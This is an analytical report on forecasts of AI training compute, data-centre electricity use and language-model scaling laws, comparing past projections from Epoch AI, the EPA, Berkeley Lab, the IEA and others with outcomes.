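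Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million. With the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful, and it would cost only another $4 million. The techniques also let a developer match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so the whole run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

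These figures are illustrative, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost almost as much as Grok 4's $500 million. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate, because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark, but even a threefold saving would have made a smaller model attractive.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that it lacked the time. Experiments take longer and cost more on large models, and good post-training data take months to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more.

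Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a second reason was OpenAI's shortage of chips. He estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, serving users already took 44% of the company's compute. He also pointed out that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he thought unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require about fivefold growth a year.

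Both explanations implied that the pause would be temporary. New data centres would relieve the shortage, and post-training would become expensive as developers used more of it. One estimate is that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take about as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

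GPT-6 Astra used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4.5, if Dean's figure for GPT-4.5 is right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". You also forecast that no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear before 2027. This has held up narrowly, since the estimate for Astra is just under 10²⁷ and presumably includes its post-training.

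### The largest models and the most capable ones

The trend in compute is very different for the most capable models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of less than 1.6× a year. Some larger models did not perform better. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks.

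Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and also ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A line through the training compute of the most capable models and a line through that of the largest models therefore both start at GPT-4 and end at Astra, averaging 3.0× growth a year. The line for the most capable models is nearly flat until late 2025 and then rises about fifteenfold in a year, whereas the line for the largest models climbs steeply until July 2025 and then almost levels off. Someone using compute to predict what AI can do would have seen a jump in 2026, but someone using it to predict demand for giant clusters would have seen a slowdown.

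Epoch AI's published rate of 5× a year is the slope of a third line, fitted to models released since 2020 that were among the five largest at release. One disappointing year therefore has little effect on it. If the data contained forty models spread evenly from January 2020 to September 2025, adding Astra, 0.77 OOM below that line, would lower the slope only from 5× to about 4.7× a year.

The fitted line may also include very little data from 2026. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard update put the total rise since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, that rise takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in January 2020 would end in about September 2025. In May 2026, You (Epoch AI) wrote that data on closed frontier models were limited after early 2025. The 5× figure is therefore best read as an average for 2020 to 2025, not as a measurement of growth in the past year.

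### Chip supply and the share given to one run

A lack of chips does not seem to have held back the largest runs after mid-2025, because the leading developers' total computing power kept growing faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 4× a year. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Growth in chip sales did slow, from about 6× a year to 2.5×, but this happened in 2024, after the rush for H100s that followed ChatGPT.

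Spending data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a dollar buys 1.49× as much computing each year, these rates imply that computing power grows about 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× at OpenAI. The true figures may be a little lower, because hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

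Astra's final run used a small part of OpenAI's computing capacity. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips match about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples again in 2026, it will average about 3.7 million H100-equivalents over the year. At 30% utilization, these would perform 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations, and Astra's run would be 2.6% of that. For GPT-4, Dean assumed the final run took 20% to 40% of the year's spending on compute.

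The slower growth of the largest run therefore seems to result mostly from how developers chose to divide their compute among training, experiments and paying users. They can change that division much faster than they can build a data centre. If OpenAI had put a tenth of its 2026 compute into one model, that model would have been back on the trend line from Grok 4.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Epoch AI's analysts have nonetheless argued several times, for different reasons, that compute growth will soon slow. One argument, from 2025, is that larger investments lengthen the delay between planning a model and releasing it. A developer can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory, which Epoch AI thinks a $300 billion investment in computing would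 require, takes four to five. Between $30 million and $300 billion, each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year.

Longer lead times matter because investors are unsure of the returns. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they will expand perhaps tenfold at a time and wait to see how much each step earns. Longer lead times lengthen each wait. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Most of the five-year delay comes from letting the waits accumulate. Adding a single year for each tenfold increase would delay the date by less than two years.

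The article also gives reasons for doubt. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments can speed up construction, and better measures of economic value might let investors judge a model before its release. Epoch AI acknowledges that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

Events have so far gone against this forecast, though the main date it gives is years away. OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than 2.2× a year. The article also expected that training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two, because developers would give them a larger share of their compute. Instead, the stock of compute grew quickly and the share given to the largest known runs fell.

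Another forecast concerns how long a run should last. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who waits can start with better ones, but has less time before the release date. If they improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T that must end on a fixed date is worth

T × e^(−rT),

which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI uses yearly gains of 3× for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training times have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

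If training times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. But the limit on training time may be lower, because the best length for a training run is only 4.6 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Crox thought possible after reasoning models arrived.

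You (May 2026) argues that the leading developers cannot keep expanding indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining growth of 4× a year would then require the world's spending on AI hardware and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. He does not expect progress to stop, since even constant spending would keep adding chips.

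Chip supply could also accelerate. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Those shipments, from one supplier in one quarter, equal a tenth of all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025.

The limits on duration and chips would reinforce each other. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A run on the 5× trend from Grok 4 would by then need 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take all of Hyperion about 220 days at 40% utilization. The equivalent run in November 2026 would take Colossus 2 just over 80 days. The capacity of even the largest planned sites is therefore growing more slowly than the trend, and by 2028 a developer keeping to the trend would have to train for close to the 8.6-month limit or use several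 sites.

### Dated forecasts that can be scored

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that training compute would grow by half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year. Starting from GPT-4, that rate gives 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used 1.7 times as much. For September 2026 it gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Astra used about a fifth less. He also expected the largest cluster in 2026 to have the capacity of about a million H100s, and Colossus 2 has passed that level.

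This is the most accurate forecast here for the size of the largest run. It was partly lucky, because actual growth was faster than 3.2× a year until mid-2025 and much slower afterwards, and the two deviations cancelled out. Anyone who checked the forecast in July 2025 would have had good reason to raise its growth rate.

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* was more detailed. It multiplied the world's stock of AI chips by the leading company's share, then by the fraction of that company's compute used for training. For the second model in the scenario, due in February 2026, this gives

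18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents,

which in eight months at 30% utilization perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | about 20 million sold |
| Leading company's chips, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's spending on compute, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
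| Largest run by May 2025 (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, July 2025) |
| Largest run by February 2026 (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

The chip forecasts were very good, although two errors partly cancelled in the world total. Dean started from 8.5 million chips at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's figures imply nearer 7 million. He also expected the stock to double in 2025, but it tripled. He split growth into 1.35× a year from better chips and 1.65× from making more of them, and identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks.

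The forecasts of training runs were much less accurate. The largest known run by February 2026 was an eighth of the predicted size, and Astra, seven months later, was less than a quarter. Dean had assumed that a company would use 40% of its compute on one model for eight months. Astra appears to have used a smaller fraction for a shorter time. Dean labelled the sections on chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed", and the one on how companies would use their compute "a best guess".

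His next forecast, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, would require a run more than twenty times the size of Astra within six months. That is very unlikely, though the leading companies may well have as many chips in total as he predicted.

A forecast of how many models would pass a threshold is harder to score. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from 10 in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. The researchers assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6× a year, then used the spread of model sizes since 2010 to estimate how many others would come close to it.

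The projection covers only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. If developers stop disclosing enough for an estimate, the count will be low however many large models they train. The projection's timing can be checked more directly. Epoch AI expected models above 10²⁷ FLOP to appear about a year after the first model above 10²⁶, which was Grok 3 in February 2025. By October 2026, twenty months after Grok 3, the estimate for OpenAI's largest model was still just short of 10²⁷. At a growth rate of 4.6× a year, a delay of eight months is a gap of about 2.8×.

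### Missing figures and uncertain boundaries

As of August 2026, Costa had found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight systems in his audit, meaning those whose parameters anyone can download, but for only eight of the 27 closed ones. The known figures therefore come mostly from the developers who publish most. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, since disclosure depends on the developer, the form of release and the date. He presents his 62 systems as an audit sample rather than a full census, so the exact proportions would differ in a larger list.

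Missing data of this kind can make growth appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose the training compute of closed models grows 5× a year, and open models grow at the same rate but use a tenth of the compute. If closed developers stop publishing, the largest known training run will stay the same size for 17 months, until open models catch up with the last published closed model. That is slightly longer than the time from Grok 4 to Astra. Analysts can also make the opposite error if they fill the gaps by assuming that hidden models are on trend, because the trend will then seem to continue even if growth has slowed.

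Even if developers disclosed everything, it would be unclear which compute to count. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text or worked solutions that other models produce, and use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train the larger one. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate synthetic data in 2024, almost as much as the 3 × 10²⁶ he inferred for its main pre-training run. According to Axios, OpenAI also used other models in a significant role to supervise Astra's training. An estimate based on the chips in the main run could leave out the compute those models used.

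Models that share a base raise a similar problem. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Outsiders often cannot tell when a company has trained a new base. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as "a new base, as a new pre-train", in remarks collected in *GPT 6*, but the version number alone would not have shown this. Dean's scenario includes a model that adds 10²⁸ FLOP of training to one that had already used 2 × 10²⁸. Its training compute is half its predecessor's if only the new training is counted, and 1.5 times as large if all of it is.

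A training run's FLOP count also depends on the numerical precision used. Chips can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same hardware running for the same time can yield twice the FLOP. Dean gives his 2027 run as either 2 × 10²⁸ or 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, depending on the precision. That twofold difference equals more than five months of growth at 5× a year.

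## Forecasts of data-centre electricity use

Analysts have forecast the electricity needs of computers since the 1990s, so these forecasts have a longer track record than forecasts of training compute. The forecasts of 1999 and 2007 were much too high, and one from 2016 was too low. Most are in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the United States uses about 4,000 TWh a year.

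### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the Internet used 8% of US electricity, or 290 TWh, and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that computing would use half the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprinted the article with Mills's subsequent dispute with Lovins, an energy analyst.

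Huber and Mills multiplied the number of devices by their assumed power and hours of use. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, and took 12 hours a week as the average time online. That makes 624 kilowatt-hours a year, which they raised to about 1,000 because business use was probably higher. But when researchers measured a PC and monitor, the two together drew only 135 watts, according to Berkeley Lab (2001), a US government laboratory. Huber and Mills also assumed 1,000 watts for routers, the devices that direct network traffic. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues pointed out in *Sorry, Wrong Number* (2002) that most routers drew 40 watts or less.

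Using measured values cut the estimate of the Internet's electricity use to about an eighth of the original. All office and network equipment used 74 TWh in 1999, or 2% of US electricity. Including telephone exchanges and the manufacture of chips and computers raised the share to about 3%, less than a quarter of the 13% published in *Forbes*.

In partial defence of his estimate, Mills told Lovins that a government survey had found computers in commercial buildings using 4% of the national electricity supply in 1995, and that his own model gave 6% for all computers that year. This comparison made his total look plausible, but it did not support the figure of 1,000 watts for a PC. US electricity use also grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000, while the Internet was spreading, than in the four years before, which weakened his case.

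Koomey and colleagues calculated that, for the forecast to come true, computing's electricity use would have to grow 15% a year for 11 years while all other uses together shrank by about a third, if total use grew as the government expected. If the total grew 3.5% a year, computing's use would have to grow 17% a year. Mills had published no forecast of equipment sales to support such rates, and had argued only that growth would outweigh any gain in efficiency. But much of the error came from the starting level. If computing's share had grown as fast as he predicted from 3% instead of 13%, it would have reached about 12% of total electricity use. The most detailed forecast of the time put the share of office and network equipment at 2% to 3.5% in 2010.

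Reports from five investment banks nevertheless repeated the *Forbes* numbers, and at least one maker of power generators considered changing its strategy because it expected demand to grow faster.

### The 2007 projection for Congress

The US Environmental Protection Agency made a much more careful forecast eight years later. EPA (2007) estimated that servers and data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. It projected that if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, they would use over 100 TWh in 2011, and that meeting this demand would require ten more power plants.

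A team led by Berkeley Lab made the estimate from the bottom up:

electricity = number of devices × energy per device × overhead for power supply and cooling.

The team looked only five years ahead, partly because forecasts of equipment shipments went no further.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. This implies about 68 TWh in 2011, so EPA's projection for that year was roughly 50% too high. EPA had expected growth of at least 10% a year, but the actual rate was about 2%.

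Most of the error came from the number of servers. Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, calculated that US data centres would have used 93% more electricity in 2010 than in 2005 if the number of servers had grown as forecast in 2007. With the actual number of servers, the increase was 53%. Koomey's best estimate was lower still, at 36%, because each server's electricity use had probably also grown more slowly than before. Companies bought fewer servers after the 2008 financial crisis, and virtualisation reduced the number they needed by letting one physical server do the work of several.

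The outcome matched one of EPA's more optimistic scenarios, in which operators ran their data centres more efficiently. Koomey considered this a coincidence, because the shortfall in servers mattered more than the improvements the scenario assumed.

### Computing without extra electricity

Electricity use then stayed nearly flat for most of a decade, although computing grew quickly. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in a 2020 paper in *Science* that data centres worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same years, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020).

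Virtualisation contributed a large part of the saving. Older servers drew nearly full power even when idle, so moving the work of five lightly used machines onto one saved almost four-fifths of the electricity. By 2018 a given workload needed a fifth as many servers as in 2010. Newer servers also drew less power when idle.

Companies meanwhile moved their work from their own server rooms to cloud providers' very large, or hyperscale, data centres, which keep their servers busier and use less energy for cooling. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres would have used over 600 TWh more between 2010 and 2020 if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level.

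Masanet's group criticised forecasts that data centres would use three or four times as much electricity within a decade. According to Data Center Dynamics, the group objected that such forecasts extended the growth in demand for computing but overlooked gains in efficiency. The group was right about the 2010s, but some of the savings came from moving work out of companies' own data centres, which could happen only once. Those data centres accounted for over 60% of US server electricity in 2014 and only about 10% in 2023, so little work remained to move.

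### A small difference between two large rates

Electricity use is the amount of computing divided by the computing done per kilowatt-hour. Its yearly growth factor is therefore

growth of electricity = growth of computing ÷ growth of efficiency.

From 2010 to 2018, compute instances grew 6.5-fold, or by a factor of 1.264 a year. Energy per instance fell about 20% a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.255 a year. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.007, so total energy use grew 0.7% a year. The table shows how this growth changes when one of the two rates changes.

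| Computing per year | Efficiency per year | Electricity per year | Electricity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.264× | 1.255× | +0.7% | 1.07× |
| 1.264× | 1.20× | +5.3% | 1.7× |
| 1.264× | 1.15× | +9.9% | 2.6× |
| 1.20× | 1.255× | −4.4% | 0.64× |
| 1.48× | 1.255× | +18% | 5.2× |

If efficiency improves 20% a year instead of 25.5%, electricity use goes from almost flat to growing 5% a year. If growth in computing slows by a similar amount, electricity use falls. A forecaster who looks only at past electricity use cannot tell how close it is to either outcome. Because the series is smooth, the prediction interval would also be narrow just before the trend changed.

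Forecasting computing alone is no better, since a forecast made that way in 2010 would have predicted a 6.5-fold rise in electricity use by 2018. Forecasting both rates avoids these mistakes but combines the errors in the two rates. If each rate in the first row could be wrong by two percentage points, electricity growth could be anywhere from −2.4% to +4.0% a year. That range is wide for a quantity that barely changed in eight years, but it more fairly reflects what anyone knew.

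### The upturn

In 2016, Shehabi and colleagues projected that American data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they already used 76 TWh in 2018, and that their use then grew by an average of 18% a year to 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. Steady growth between those dates would put 2020 use at about 106 TWh. Growth was speeding up, so the true figure was probably somewhat lower, and the forecast was up to 30% too low.

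The error would have been larger if the starting level had been correct. The 2024 report lowered the estimate for 2014 from 70 TWh to about 60 TWh, partly because the earlier model's power figures for some of the largest servers were far too high. The same 4% growth from 60 TWh would have given only 62 TWh in 2020.

The 2016 scenarios did not include the rise of AI. Servers with specialised AI chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and over 40 TWh in 2023. Conventional servers' use also rose, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh. AI therefore accounts for a little over half of the increase in server electricity use. The rest is consistent with the savings from virtualisation and cloud computing running out, but Shehabi and colleagues do not separate that effect from faster growth in ordinary computing.

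Berkeley Lab researchers worked on both the 2007 and 2016 projections and used much the same bottom-up method. The first projection was too high and the second too low. The method estimates current use well because it starts from equipment that companies have bought, but projecting future use requires a forecast of sales. The 2007 projection assumed too many servers, and the 2016 one assumed that shipments would keep growing 3% a year.

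### Scenarios for 2028 and 2030

Shehabi and colleagues give a range of 325 to 580 TWh for US data centres in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity, which implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023. They varied the number of AI chips shipped, how hard and how often the chips run, and the efficiency of cooling. AI servers draw 60% of their rated power for 75% of the year in the low case, and 80% for 85% of the year in the high case. These two assumptions alone make the electricity an AI server uses over the year while running about 1.5 times as high in the high case. Shehabi and colleagues give no probability that actual use will fall within the range, so it is not a prediction interval.

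The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, which is growth of 14% a year. The IEA says this projection is close to the central path in its April 2025 report.

| Forecast | Start | Projection | Growth per year | Outcome |
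|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2007 (US) | 61 TWh in 2006 | over 100 TWh in 2011 | at least 10% | about 68 TWh |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2016 (US) | 70 TWh in 2014 | 73 TWh in 2020 | 0.7% | up to 106 TWh |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 (US) | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 13–27% | within range in 2025 |
| IEA, 2026 (world) | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 14% | not yet known |

The IEA's growth rate for the world is near the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range for the United States. The top of that range, 27% a year, is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast. If American data centres' electricity use kept growing at that rate from 2028 to 2030, it would reach about 935 TWh, almost the IEA's total for the whole world.

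Data-centre electricity use worldwide grew 17% in 2025, which the IEA says matched its projections. For the United States, the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that total electricity demand rose 2% and that data centres contributed around half of the increase. Their share was roughly 40 TWh. Assuming steady growth, Berkeley Lab's low case would add 26 TWh in 2025 and its high case 60 TWh, so the outcome was a little below the middle of the range. Both checks cover only a year or two, and the 2016 forecast would also have looked accurate after one year.

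The IEA's central projection depends on slower growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres. Their use grew 50% in 2025, but the agency expects it only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. It expects this slowdown because of shortages of memory chips, grid equipment and finance. It thinks these shortages have made the scenarios with the fastest near-term growth less likely, although it sees a chance of higher demand after 2030.

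Efficiency is now even harder to forecast than in the 2010s, because it depends on what counts as a unit of computing. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI electricity use rises 50% while each task needs a tenth of the energy, the number of tasks has grown fifteenfold. If efficiency had improved fifteenfold instead of tenfold, the same growth in tasks would have left electricity use flat. But the mix of tasks is also changing, and generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. Efficiency can also be measured by the computing power of chips. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, which suggests, given a 50% rise in electricity use, that computing per kilowatt-hour only about doubled.

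Spending is also a poor guide to electricity use. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that figure to rise by 75% in 2026, several times the growth rate it projects for electricity use. Some of that money pays for buildings and equipment that will not draw power until later.

### Projects counted more than once

Many utilities forecast demand from the projects that developers propose to them. A developer who has not yet chosen a site may approach several utilities, and each may add the same data centre to its forecast. Shehabi and colleagues say their method avoids the overestimates this causes. They cite a dispute in Georgia, where Microsoft objected that Georgia Power was overestimating demand from projects that had not yet chosen it as their supplier. Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, had raised its forecast of yearly sales growth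 from 1–2% to 6%. Microsoft buys a great deal of electricity and has an interest in keeping prices low, and outsiders could not easily check who was right because the utility had blacked out much of its planning documents.

A second bias comes from the size of each request. Data centres fill up with servers gradually, and the IEA notes that the grid connections requested for them are often larger than they need at first. Berkeley Lab assumes that data centres use half their capacity on average to convert annual use of 325 to 580 TWh into 74 to 132 gigawatts of capacity.

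The two biases, counting duplicate applications and assuming full use, multiply. Suppose a developer plans one 1-gigawatt data centre and applies to three utilities. Adding up the applications and assuming full use gives 3 gigawatts running all year, or 26 TWh. One data centre running at half its capacity uses 4.4 TWh, a sixth as much. Each utility could correct for the duplication by counting a third of a gigawatt, but only if it knew about the other two applications. It would also have to allow for projects that are never built.

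Planners have a reasonable reply, which is that they must commit to power plants and lines before they know the demand. Grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres they serve. If running short costs more than having idle plant, a planner should aim above the median forecast. The best capacity is the level that demand will stay below with probability

cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of idle capacity),

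where both costs are per gigawatt. If a missing gigawatt costs three times as much as an idle one, this gives 75%. Treating every value between 74 and 132 gigawatts as equally likely, the planner should prepare for about 118 gigawatts, although the midpoint is 103.

A plan that turns out too high does not necessarily reflect a bad forecast, because planners can reasonably add a margin to an honest estimate of demand. But duplicate applications inflate the estimate itself, before the planner adds the margin. Other customers may pay for the excess capacity. If utilities had planned for EPA's 2007 projection, they would have built ten power plants, most of them for demand that did not arrive.

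Better information would reduce the problem, and the IEA recommends that technology companies disclose more and that the queues for grid connections be reformed. It also suggests connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of power. Underestimating demand then does less harm, so planners can plan for demand closer to the median forecast.

Utilities have consistently overestimated both peak and average demand in past forecasts, according to research that Shehabi and colleagues cite. Discounting utilities' current forecasts by the same amount could now be too large a correction, because the past errors come largely from a period when electricity demand was growing slowly.

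## Scaling laws as forecasts of training loss

A scaling law extends a trend from small training runs to larger ones, whereas forecasts of compute and electricity extend a trend through time. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their loss (the error a model makes in predicting text), and use the curve to predict the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and give a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven, because e^1.94 is about 7.

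The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind paper usually called Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

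The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, then searched for the five constants that best fit the formula to the measured losses. They used an error measure that gives outliers less weight. Such a search can stop at a poor fit, so they ran it from 4,500 different starting combinations and kept the best result.

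### Larger models or more text

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 1 − a.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power *a* = 0.73. They concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* at about 0.5, which implies that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

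| | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens | Model size for 10× compute | Tokens for 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |

Developers followed the first rule for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, or 1.1 per parameter.

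Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at Gopher's compute, about 190 times the largest budget at which they had compared models of different sizes. They predicted that the best model would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. The published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, and did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

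Other differences may also have helped Chinchilla in this comparison. It used a better training algorithm, and because it had seen over four times as much text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages. The test also could not show exactly which size was best, because the loss changes very little near the optimum. The formula, with unrounded constants, predicts that a model of about 40 billion parameters would have had a loss only 0.003 lower than Chinchilla's. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Gopher was too large, but weak evidence on whether a is 0.46 or 0.51.

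Gopher had four times as many parameters as it should have had. According to the constants that other researchers later refitted, it used only about twice the compute that a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers that the rest of the network can process. In a large model these are a tiny share of the total, but in a small one they can be most of it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, fitted a simple relation between the two counts:

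all parameters = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3),

where n is the count without embeddings. A model with n of 1 million has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with n of 1 billion has 1.05 billion. Kaplan's count therefore rises 1,000-fold between them, while the actual size rises only about 180-fold. This makes the best model size appear to grow too quickly with compute.

Pearce and Song then used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

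In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated Kaplan's experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates.

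| Procedure, each row adding to the last | Exponent, RefinedWeb text | Exponent, OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

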